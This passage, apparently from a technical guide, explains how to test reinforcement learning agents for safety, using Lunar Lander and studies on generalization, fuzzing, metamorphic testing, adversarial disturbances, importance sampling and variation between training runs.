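| Rock included in the observation | Where the rock is before contact | The agent did not learn to avoid it, if a safe route exists |
| Steady change in wind or engine power | Its effect on the lander's motion | The agent has no memory, or did not learn to adjust |
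| Sudden engine failure near the ground | Nothing until it happens | The agent left too little room for error, or recovery was impossible |
| Rough ground beside the pad | Nothing until contact, but the pad is always flat | The agent did not keep to the pad |
| Unobserved rock that moves between episodes | Nothing until contact | Mostly bad luck |

Wind is one hazard that an agent can infer from its observations. With the engines off and a wind force of 14.3, the lander's horizontal velocity changes by about 0.058 units per second at each step, which appears in the observation as a change of about 0.012. Because the observations are exact, two successive readings are enough to estimate the wind. The tester can make this possible by giving the policy its last few observations together or by using a network with memory.

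To find out whether missing information caused the failures, a tester can train a second agent that receives the hidden value, such as the current wind force, as an extra input. If the second agent lands safely and the original crashes, the missing information is the likely cause. If both crash, something else is causing the failures.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind with simulated robots. Gravity, mass, friction and two other properties varied between episodes. Six existing safe methods received the true values, while the new method had to estimate the changes from the robot's recent motion. The new method also used a shield, a program that predicts the results of several possible actions and blocks those that look unsafe.

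In conditions outside the training range, the new method balanced low cost and high return most consistently. Two of the informed methods, CPO and Sauté, kept their costs low but lost much of their return, and the other four gave variable results. Giving a method the true values was therefore not enough to ensure a good balance, possibly because the networks had not received those values as inputs during training.

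### Three ways to choose the test conditions

Once the test is sound, the tester has to decide how far its conditions should differ from those in training. Suppose an agent trains in Lunar Lander with the wind power drawn at random from 0 to 5 and from 10 to 15. Three test designs support different claims:

| Design | Wind power in the test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 0 to 5 and 10 to 15, with fresh test-episode seeds | The policy lands safely in new episodes of the kind it trained on |
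| Interpolation | 6 to 9 | The policy also copes with strengths between those it trained on |
| Extrapolation | 16 to 20 | The policy copes with stronger wind, up to 20 |

None of these results supports a claim about a wind power of 25.

Lunar Lander's wind varies during each episode, which weakens the interpolation test. At a wind power of 15, the force passes through every value between about −14 and 14, so an agent trained at that power has already experienced all the forces that occur at a power of 8. A setting that stays constant within an episode, such as gravity, makes a better interpolation test. For example, an agent could train at gravity settings of −6 and −10 and be tested at −8.

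Papers do not all use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in the same way. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses "interpolation" for any test with conditions similar to those in training, including fresh draws from the same range. Each of its six control tasks has three versions, one with fixed physics, one with physics drawn at random from a range, and an extreme one with every property drawn from outside that range. In its experiments, extrapolation was harder than interpolation. The standard algorithms A2C and PPO, when trained on varied physics, generally handled new conditions better than two methods designed for that purpose.

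An extrapolation test needs a separate result for each direction of change, because low and high values may cause different problems and an average could hide a failure at one end. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues trained their robots with physical properties between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. They also increased the number of obstacles in the same test, so the results do not show how much of any decline came from the changed physics and how much from the added obstacles.

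A test can extrapolate from training just by changing the number of objects. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained groups of three agents among three obstacles in two-dimensional tasks and six in three-dimensional ones, then added more agents and obstacles without enlarging the map. Existing methods became unsafe as the number of agents grew, while the paper's own method stayed safe. The map eventually becomes too crowded to cross in such a test, so the tester should run a reference controller at every level of crowding to check that the task is still possible.

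#### How far a result extends

Some theory supports modest extrapolation. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the chance of entering an unsafe state after conditions change:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \alpha + L\,\delta$$

Here α is the chance under the original conditions, δ is the size of the change, and *L* measures how sensitive safety is to that change. If α is 2% and each extra unit of wind power adds at most 1 percentage point, the chance after a 5-unit increase is at most 7%.

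The bound assumes that the physics and the safety cost change smoothly with the conditions. A tester also rarely knows *L*, and a value estimated in mild wind may be far too low for strong wind. So although the formula explains why a small change is usually less dangerous than a large one, it cannot replace a test in the new conditions.

#### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

A policy may do worse in new conditions because they are harder for any agent, or because it was not trained in them. To separate these causes, the tester can train another set of policies in the test conditions and compare the two sets there.

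In the Reacher experiment, policies trained with gravity succeeded in 99.3% of episodes under gravity, but in 86.2% when the random payload and other disturbances were added without retraining. Policies trained with the disturbances succeeded in 95.2% of episodes under the same disturbances. Of the 13.1-percentage-point drop, about 4 points come from the harder conditions and 9 from the lack of training in them. The drop in the calm-to-windy landings described earlier divides more evenly, with about 15 points from the harder conditions and 12 from the lack of training.

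### Lava in unseen layouts

Agents can fail even in the mildest of the three designs, where the test episodes come from the same distribution as the training episodes. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) showed this with grids of 5 by 5 squares. Each grid had one goal square, which earned the agent 1 point, and one lava square, which lost the agent 1 point. An episode ended when the agent reached either square or after 50 steps. In one version, the agent saw the whole grid. In a harder version, it started with a view of 3 by 3 squares and uncovered the rest as it moved.

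DQN agents were trained on a limited number of layouts and tested on new ones, with nine training seeds for each method. Agents that performed perfectly on their training layouts still entered lava in some of the new ones, even after training on 1,000 layouts. When they failed to reach the goal, they often ended in the lava instead of running out of time.

Two changes reduced the number of lava deaths:

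- **An ensemble.** Nine separately trained networks each estimated the value of every action, and the agent followed the average. In one example, a single network would have moved into the lava, but the average of all nine pointed elsewhere.
- **A blocking classifier.** A separate network learned from the training episodes which moves led straight into lava. If it judged the agent's preferred move dangerous, the agent tried its next choice. If it rejected every move, the episode ended.

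With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a classifier reached the goal less often than plain DQN, possibly because the classifier blocked too many harmless moves. Kenton and colleagues accepted this because they counted a time-out as an acceptable failure and touching lava as an unacceptable one. An idle agent would therefore have had a perfect safety record, so their second measure, the share of layouts solved, is essential.

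#### When the harm comes later

In the same study, Kenton and colleagues then used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels). Combining the five agents, by majority vote or by averaging, barely reduced deaths in new levels, with a slight improvement only for agents trained on 10 levels.

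They suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grids, the agent enters the lava on the step after its mistake. In CoinRun, it lands in the lava several steps after jumping and can't change course in the air. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways. The CoinRun agents used a different learning algorithm and network type, their ensemble had five members instead of nine, and they had no blocking classifier.

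Kenton and colleagues also tested whether an agent could predict its own death and call for human help. They based the prediction on the average of five agents' value estimates and on how much those estimates disagreed. Disagreement was a useful warning one step before the lava when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It was less useful when they had trained on more levels or when the warning had to come ten steps ahead. A one-step warning is also of little use when the agent is already in mid-air, unless the person who receives it can stop the fall.

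Lunar Lander is closer to CoinRun than to the grids. A lander falling at 5 units per second needs about 33 steps of continuous main-engine thrust to stop, and drops about 1.7 units in that time. A classifier that blocked only the last action before contact would intervene far too late.

### Safe training, unsafe patients

More recent work has tested whether agents that meet a safety limit in training still meet it under other conditions. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator of diabetes treatment in which the agent recommends insulin doses and meals. They trained eight safe reinforcement learning methods on one simulated patient per group, then tested them on nine others. The agents could not observe how each patient's body responded to insulin.

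The main measure was the share of time that a patient's blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre:

| Method | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

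Seven of the eight methods exceeded the 80% target on the training patient, but none exceeded it on the unseen patients. PCPO, which projects each policy update back towards the safety limit, showed no drop only because it was already performing badly. A small gap between training and test results is therefore evidence of safety only if the paper also reports the level of performance.

This was a severe test because an agent trained on only one patient must extrapolate to nearly every other patient. Episodes also lengthened from one simulated day in training to seven in the test. If the figures for the training patient came from one-day episodes, the longer treatment may explain some of the gap.

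A shield recovered part of the loss. It predicted the patient's glucose after each likely recommendation and discouraged those that would take it out of range. Among type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by about 14 percentage points, to 93.0%. In type 1 patients, it did not increase time in range for two of the eight methods, and in patients without pumps, it made glucose levels less stable with three methods. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made treatment worse, because it corrected high glucose so strongly that it then had to correct low glucose.

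### Safety during learning and after it

All the results above concern policies after training. Kenton and colleagues assumed that training took place in a simulator, where falling into lava harms nobody. If an agent must learn on a real machine, failures during training also matter. A method can reduce those failures without making the final policy safer.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this in Lunar Lander. The agent cannot observe its height above the uneven ground, so the only reliably safe place to land is the pad. An automatic teacher monitored each flight and intervened when the lander came too low outside the pad, or was moving too fast or tilted too far for its height over the pad. The teacher then moved the lander to a safer position, upright and motionless, and the flight continued.

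The teacher had two versions of this rule. "Narrow" confined the lander to a thin column above the pad, which made the task easy to learn but left much of the sky unexplored. "Wide" let the lander approach from the sides. The best teacher started with Narrow and switched to Wide once the agent had made enough progress. It used what it had learned from earlier agents to decide when to switch.

Turchetta and colleagues trained ten agents in each way, then tested them without the teacher:

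| Training | Average failures during training | Success after training | Failure after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then Wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The best teacher cut failures during training by a factor of more than 700, but afterwards its agents failed slightly more often than agents that had trained alone. When Turchetta and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds, the order reversed, with success rates of 89.2% for the best teacher and 88.5% for no teacher, so the two are probably about equal. The two percentages for Narrow add up to more than 100, so they cannot both be shares of the same episodes. In the repeat, Narrow had 72.7% success and 23.4% crashes, which is still the worst result of the four.

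Agents trained only with Narrow had the fewest failures during training but the most afterwards, because they had learned to fly with help always available to rescue them. A low failure count during training is therefore no substitute for a test with the help switched off.

The figure of 1.6 also excludes failures that occurred while the teacher was being developed. To improve its timing, the teacher first trained several other groups of agents, and the researchers scored those agents by letting them fly without protection. A team using this method on real vehicles would have to count those crashes too, unless it had developed the teacher in simulation.

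Testing without the teacher was the right choice, because the teacher could stop a falling lander in mid-air, which is possible in a simulator but not in flight. A shield like the one in the diabetes study, however, can keep working after training. If the developer intends to leave it on, the main safety result should come from a test with the shield. A second test without it would show how much the policy depends on the shield.

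## Estimating rare failures by random trials and directed search

A policy that crashes in one landing out of 200 will get through most short tests without crashing. A tester can run many more random episodes to estimate how often the policy crashes, or search for conditions that make it crash to learn what can go wrong. A search usually finds failures sooner, but the number of failures it finds can't be used to estimate the crash rate.

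### How many random episodes a test needs

If a policy has a true crash rate *p* and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no crash in *n* episodes is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an agent crashes in 0.5% of episodes, about 61% of 100-episode tests (0.995<sup>100</sup>) would contain no crashes.

After a test with no crashes, the tester can calculate how high the crash rate might still be. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a crash-free test would happen only 5% of the time:

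$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Episodes without a crash | 95% upper bound on the crash rate | Chance that a policy with a 0.5% crash rate gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Completing 100 episodes without a crash supports the claim that a policy's crash rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% requires about 600 episodes without a crash. A policy with a true crash rate of 0.1% would complete 600 episodes without a crash only 55% of the time, so the tester should plan a longer test that allows for a few crashes.

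It takes far more episodes to tell two policies apart. A standard approximation for the number each policy needs is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two crash rates. The value of *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For crash rates of 0.5% and 1%,

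$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.004975 + 0.0099)}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

For rates ten times lower, 0.05% and 0.1%, each policy needs about 47,000 episodes.

These formulas assume that the episodes are independent, that they all come from the same distribution of conditions, and that the tester fixes their number in advance. A tester who runs several batches of 100 episodes and reports only the one without a crash violates the last assumption. The comparison formula also assumes that each policy flies different episodes. If both fly the same test-episode seeds, a paired test, which uses only the seeds where exactly one policy crashes, may need fewer episodes. Because training runs vary, either result applies only to the two trained policies, not to the methods that produced them.

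For very reliable agents, random testing can take more episodes than training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used fewer than 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

### A directed search, step by step

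Fuzzing is a software testing method that runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs to find some that make it fail. For Lunar Lander, a simple version works like this:

1. **Choose the inputs to vary.** The tester varies the horizontal and vertical parts of the initial push, each between −1,000 and 1,000. A fixed test-episode seed keeps the ground and engine noise the same, so each push leads to exactly one flight.
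2. **Define failure.** The lander crashes or leaves the view.
3. **Fill a pool with random pushes.** The program flies each push twice, the second time with a slight change. The difference between the two returns is the push's sensitivity.
4. **Select a promising push.** The program picks one from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
5. **Mutate it.** The program adds a small random change and flies the new push.
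6. **Sort the result.** If the lander fails, the program saves the push as a failure. If the lander succeeds but earns a lower return than it did before the mutation, the program adds the new push to the pool.
7. **Repeat** from step 4 until the test budget runs out.

Suppose a slight change to one push lowers the return from 230 to 190, and a slight change to another lowers it from 240 to 230. Their sensitivities are 40 and 10, so the program is four times as likely to select the first push. The method assumes that a policy is closer to failure where small changes have large effects.

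In 2022, Pang and colleagues introduced MDPFuzz, a more elaborate version that also keeps pushes that lead to unusual flights. It uses a statistical model of the states seen so far to identify these flights. An evolutionary search instead tests a population of pushes, keeps those with the lowest returns and varies them to create the next population.

### The MDPFuzz replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) rebuilt MDPFuzz in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* and compared it with the simple fuzzer and random testing on seven tasks. They gave each method a budget of 5,000 tests and repeated most experiments with five search seeds.

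Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six tasks, including CartPole and a driving simulator. In Lunar Lander, all three methods performed equally well. The simple fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every task, so MDPFuzz's statistical model did not help. In most tasks, the model also more than doubled the running time.

This contradicts the original study, in which MDPFuzz did better than the simple fuzzer. Mazouni and Gotlieb found errors in the original code that may explain part of the difference. In one task, the code stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The states changed during each episode, so the pool filled with states from the end of episodes, many of them already failures.

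To study the effect of the random initial push in Lunar Lander, they ran the policy with four million evenly spaced pushes, and it failed in about 0.5% of cases. The standard environment draws each component of the push uniformly from the same range, so this is a true failure rate, but only for one landscape and one sequence of engine noise. At that rate, 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures.

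Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the failures formed clusters, including a dense one among pushes downwards and to the right. They had expected the failures to be scattered evenly, which would give a search no pattern to follow. Clusters should help a search, because a mutation of one failing push is likely to fail too. Mazouni and Gotlieb did not explain the draw.

An exhaustive check like this is possible only because there are just two inputs. One version of BipedalWalker, a task in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, has 15 terrain settings with four values each, or more than a billion combinations.

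#### A search that did better

Directed search can still outperform random testing in Lunar Lander. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) used the same range of pushes and the same budget of 5,000 tests. A search called MAP-Elites found up to about three times as many failures as random testing (206% more). MDPFuzz again only matched random testing.

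MAP-Elites sorts flights into a 50 by 50 grid by the lander's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. For each cell, it keeps the push that led to the lowest return, and it mutates these pushes to create new ones. This prevents the search from using all its trials on one kind of landing.

Mazouni and colleagues suspect that MDPFuzz did badly because its statistical model had unsuitable settings. The replication makes this unlikely, since the simple fuzzer has no such model and also performed about the same as random testing.

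Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) offer another possible reason in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A well-trained agent earns high returns almost everywhere, so its returns give a search little guidance. In CartPole, every successful episode earns the same return. But MAP-Elites also uses returns, so this cannot fully explain the draw in Lunar Lander.

Their own method chooses tests without using returns. The tester first identifies the conditions that should be hardest, which for Lunar Lander means a high initial speed. The program tests those conditions early, then fills the largest gaps between the cases it has already tried. For example, if it has tested horizontal pushes of −1,000, −800, −400 and 400, it next tests 1,000, which is 600 away from the nearest earlier test, and then 0. Across their benchmarks, this method found a first failure in less than half as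 many tests as random testing.

#### Different searches find different failures

In its Lunar Lander demonstration, *Gimitest* used random testing, an evolutionary search and the simple fuzzer to test one publicly available policy on a fixed landscape. The evolutionary search and the fuzzer each found specific clusters of failures, while random testing showed more broadly that pushes downwards and to the right were dangerous. The policy also fired the left engine more often in the two directed searches and the main engine more often in random tests.

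A map of failures from a directed search partly reflects which cases the search tested. An area with no recorded failures may be safe, or it may be untested.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five published search methods with random testing in three environments. Random testing did better than many of the methods on simple tasks, while directed search was more useful in complex ones. MDPFuzz found the most failures overall, but they varied little. A tester should therefore include random testing as a baseline and should not judge a search only by its number of failures, since 100 near-identical crashes may reveal a single weakness.

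Kang and colleagues also showed that developers can use the failures to retrain a policy and make it more robust. The retrained policy then needs to be tested again, so they kept a separate set of 1,000 random cases. They also used this set to check whether retraining had caused failures in cases the policy used to handle.

### Failing an easier case

A directed search tends to find extreme conditions, where a crash may be unavoidable. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same case. This check undercounts avoidable failures because it discards those that both policies share.

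*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) presents a check that needs only the policy under test. The check relaxes a test case, which means making it easier. If the policy succeeds in the original case but fails in the relaxed one, the failure was avoidable. This is metamorphic testing, which compares a program's results on related inputs when nobody knows the correct result for each one.

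#### A landing example

Suppose a policy lands safely from a certain position and speed. The tester lowers the ground and the pad by 2 units, then restarts the lander with the same position, speed and random numbers for the engines. If the lander now crashes, the policy has a fault.

The lower ground is easier because the lander could repeat its successful flight down to the old ground level, then use the extra 2 units to slow further and settle on the pad. The policy crashes because it acts differently when it observes a greater height.

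This argument depends on several conditions:

- The lander has enough fuel for a longer flight. In Lunar Lander, fuel is unlimited.
- It has enough time left before the step limit.
- It is upright and slow enough at the old ground level to stay under control.
- The extra space contains no wind or hazard. With wind, a longer flight also means longer exposure to it.

Other changes may sound as if they make the task easier when they don't. Weaker gravity gives the lander more time, but with no gravity at all it would never settle on the pad.

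#### The formal condition

Eniser and colleagues call a case *t* a relaxation of a case *s* if, for every policy that could fly *s*, some policy for *t* succeeds under all the same random numbers, and possibly under others. Let *P*<sub>π</sub> be the tested policy's chance of failure and *P*\* the lowest chance that any policy could achieve. If the tested policy fails more often in the easier case, then

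$$P^*(t) \le P^*(s) \le P_\pi(s) < P_\pi(t)$$

The first inequality holds because *t* is easier, and the second because no policy can do better than the best one. Some policy must therefore fail less often in *t* than the tested policy does.

For each case in which the policy failed, Eniser and colleagues generated up to 500 slightly harder versions. If the policy succeeded in any of them with the same random numbers, the original failure was avoidable. The changes had to be small because a policy is unlikely to succeed in a case much harder than one it has failed.

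In Lunar Lander, 24-hour runs revealed an average of 59 such faults each. At least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a fault would have greatly overstated the number of faults. Many of the unavoidable failures began after a series of random actions, which can leave the lander in a position from which it can't recover.

A failure under one set of random numbers can still be bad luck, because an action that is sensible on average may lead to a crash if the engine happens to produce little thrust. Eniser and colleagues checked for this by running the policy 50 times from each case and comparing the failure rates. In Lunar Lander, 98% of the faults remained after this check.

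*Gimitest* applied the same idea to CartPole, where it treated a smaller initial pole angle as easier, and found more than 100 faults. This assumption is less secure, because if a pole leans right while swinging left, the lean may keep it from falling to the left, and a smaller angle could make the case harder. CartPole has no randomness after the start, so the failures still count as faults if any policy could have balanced the pole, but the tester has to show that separately.

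*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how to generate such comparisons automatically in classical planning, where a formal model describes every action. For a physics simulation like Lunar Lander, a tester must still argue that one case is easier than another.

### An opponent that chooses the disturbances

The searches above choose only the starting conditions. A tester can also train a second agent to change the conditions during the flight. Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), using a simulated lunar lander that moves in three dimensions but does not rotate.

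They trained the lander with PPO in three stages:

1. It learned to land without disturbances.
2. It practised with random disturbances that gradually became stronger.
3. It trained against an opponent, with the two taking turns to improve.

The opponent controlled an outside force, the error in the engine's thrust direction, and the engine's loss of efficiency. It had to keep all three within the same limits as the random disturbances and could change each only slightly per step. Its reward was the lander's final distance from the target.

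The opponent made the lander trained on random disturbances much less precise, even though its disturbances were never stronger than those used in that training. Random draws had rarely produced sequences this damaging, such as a force that builds up at the worst moment of the descent. The lander also observed the current disturbances, so a lack of information about them does not explain the result.

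Training against the opponent made the lander more robust to strong disturbances, including some beyond the training range, but less precise in some milder conditions. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and suggest mixing calm, random and opponent-controlled flights in training. They measured landing precision over 100 flights per scenario, too few to estimate a crash rate near 0.5%.

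In Lunar Lander, a tester could let an opponent set the wind force between −15 and 15 and limit how fast it changes. At the default power, the built-in wind changes by at most about 0.8 units per step, so the same limit would rule out larger jumps. A crash would show that a dangerous wind exists within those limits, but not how often it would occur, because real wind does not respond to the lander's movements.

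### Turning a search into a failure rate

A directed search tests dangerous pushes more often than they would normally occur, so finding 400 failures in 5,000 pushes does not mean the policy has a failure rate of 8%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks, and notes that common search methods cover only a limited part of the conditions that cause failure.

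A tester can still concentrate on dangerous conditions and recover the normal failure rate by giving each result a weight. This method is called importance sampling:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,C_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the condition in test *i*, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the policy fails and 0 otherwise. The condition normally occurs with probability *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), and the tester selected it with probability *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*).

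Suppose 5% of normal pushes fall in a dangerous region, but the tester takes half of 1,000 tests from it:

| | Dangerous region | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal pushes | 5% | 95% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 |
| Failures | 40 of 500 | 1 of 500 |

The policy failed in 4.1% of the tests, but the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{40 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 1.9}{1{,}000} = 0.59\%$$

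The single failure outside the dangerous region contributes almost a third of this estimate, so the standard error is about 0.20 percentage points, only slightly below the 0.24 that 1,000 random tests would give. The method reduces the error much more when nearly all the failures lie in the region the tester samples heavily.

The estimate is correct on average only if every condition that can cause a failure has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A fuzzer does not normally record these chances, and its small mutations may never reach some conditions, so a tester can't correct the estimate by reweighting the fuzzer's failures afterwards. It is better to use the search to find dangerous regions, then choose fixed sampling probabilities and run a new set of tests.

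#### Learning where to sample

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier stages of its training, when it failed more often. This works only if the earlier versions failed in similar ways.

To find a failure, the researchers generated many starting conditions and tested the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they selected conditions in proportion to their usual probability multiplied by the square root of the predicted risk. A condition with a predicted risk of 4% was therefore twice as likely to be selected as an equally common one with a risk of 1%. They then weighted the results to correct for selecting riskier conditions more often.

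| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided by the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided by the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The figures for estimating the failure rate are the numbers of tests needed for a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate. The predictor saves less work in estimating the rate than in finding a failure, because the tests for an estimate have to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop after finding one.

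#### When the sampling misses a region

If the predictor wrongly treats a dangerous condition as safe, the tests will rarely include it, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) illustrates this using a mathematical example with three separate failure regions. Methods that adjust their sampling as they go can easily miss the third, which biases the estimate.

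Mixing in some ordinary random tests is one way to keep a directed search from excluding any type of condition. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated four-legged robot that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. The researchers sampled dangerous terrain more heavily but chose terrain evenly at random 1% of the time, so every type in their set remained possible. Random testing alone would have needed about 280,000 episodes to record 100 failures. They used about 120,000 weighted episodes for each version of the robot.

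Very unequal weights create another problem, because a few tests can dominate the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of tests when all the weights are the same. In an experiment with a physical robot arm, He and colleagues ran 50 weighted episodes with an effective sample size of only 12.4. A tester should report the effective sample size along with the weighted estimate and its margin of error.

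Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the guided ones. If the random tests produce several failures, the tester uses the failure rate from those tests. Otherwise, the tester uses the weighted estimate from the guided tests. At worst, this doubles the number of episodes.

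## Comparing agents across training runs, tuning and levels of caution

A crash rate from a thousand test episodes describes only the policy tested. Rerunning the same training program with a new seed may produce a policy that flies much better or much worse. A tester therefore has to decide whether to evaluate one trained policy, which a developer plans to use, or a training method, which other people will use to train their own policies.

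### One policy or a training method

Suppose a developer trains five Lunar Lander policies that differ only in their training seed. Their crash rates are 1%, 1%, 2%, 1% and 40%.

The mean crash rate across the policies is 9% and the median is 1%. No single policy has a crash rate near 9%, and the median would still be 1% if the worst policy crashed in every episode. A developer who will use only the first policy needs that policy's crash rate, which is 1%, with a margin of error that depends on the number of test episodes. For someone who plans to repeat the training, the important result is that one run in five produced a dangerous policy.

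More test episodes can't solve this problem. If the developer trains *k* policies and tests each in *m* episodes, the variance of the mean crash rate is

$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k} + \frac{v}{k\,m}$$

Here σ<sub>run</sub> is the standard deviation of the true crash rate across training runs, and *v* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the policies. With 200 test episodes per policy, the second term contributes an error of about 0.8 percentage points, and 20,000 episodes would reduce this to 0.08. The first term contributes about 7.7 points in both cases, and only more training runs can reduce it.

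The developer should report the crash rate of every run, along with the mean, the median and the number of runs that exceeded a limit set in advance. Some common summaries would hide the bad run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. In this example it is about 1.3%, because it excludes the 40% run. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the ordinary mean, partly because anyone who wants an algorithm to work reliably needs a measure that includes its worst results.

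### Intervals across training runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". It gives a simple 95% confidence interval for the mean of *n* runs:

$$\bar X \pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the runs' results and *t* is 2.78 for five runs. For the five landers, the interval runs from −12% to 31%. A negative crash rate is impossible, and the formula works poorly here because one result is so far from the others.

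According to the textbook, bootstrap intervals are often more robust. The tester draws five results at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these means form the interval, which here runs from about 1% to 25%. This interval is more believable, but about a third of the draws leave out the bad run, and none can include a kind of failure that did not occur in the five runs.

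A tester can also resample the test episodes. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first resamples training runs and then test items within each run. It warns that the resulting interval is only approximate with three training runs, because they allow just ten different combinations.

Resampling only the test items compares two fixed policies rather than the methods that trained them. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) used simulations based on image models to measure the error from using this resampling to compare methods. When variation between runs was large, the resulting nominal 95% interval contained the true difference between methods only about 53% of the time, however many runs it averaged. A two-stage interval contained it 83.5% of the time with two runs, and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight.

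For safety, it may be more useful to estimate the chance that a new training run will produce an acceptable policy. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) estimates this chance with a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that also works when all runs succeed or all fail. If all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is 92.9% to 100%. By the same formula, if one of five trained policies is dangerous, the 95% interval for the chance of getting a dangerous policy is 4% to 62%. Even if all five were safe, the upper limit would be 43%.

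### How many training runs a ranking needs

The number of runs needed depends on the difference that the tester wants to detect. To compare two methods with the same standard deviation σ between runs, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where Δ is the true difference and the *z* values are the same as in the earlier formula for comparing crash rates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, applies this to runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes 99. In the windy landings described earlier, the standard deviation between runs was 26.3 points for PPO and 3.0 for PPL. When the two methods differ in this way, the sum of their variances (26.3² + 3.0²) replaces 2σ² in the formula, so confirming PPL's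 lead of 3.4 points would take about 480 runs of each method.

Jordan and colleagues argue that reliable rankings often take too much computation to produce. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic environments and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then drew smaller samples from these results to simulate what a researcher would find with 10 to 1,000 runs.

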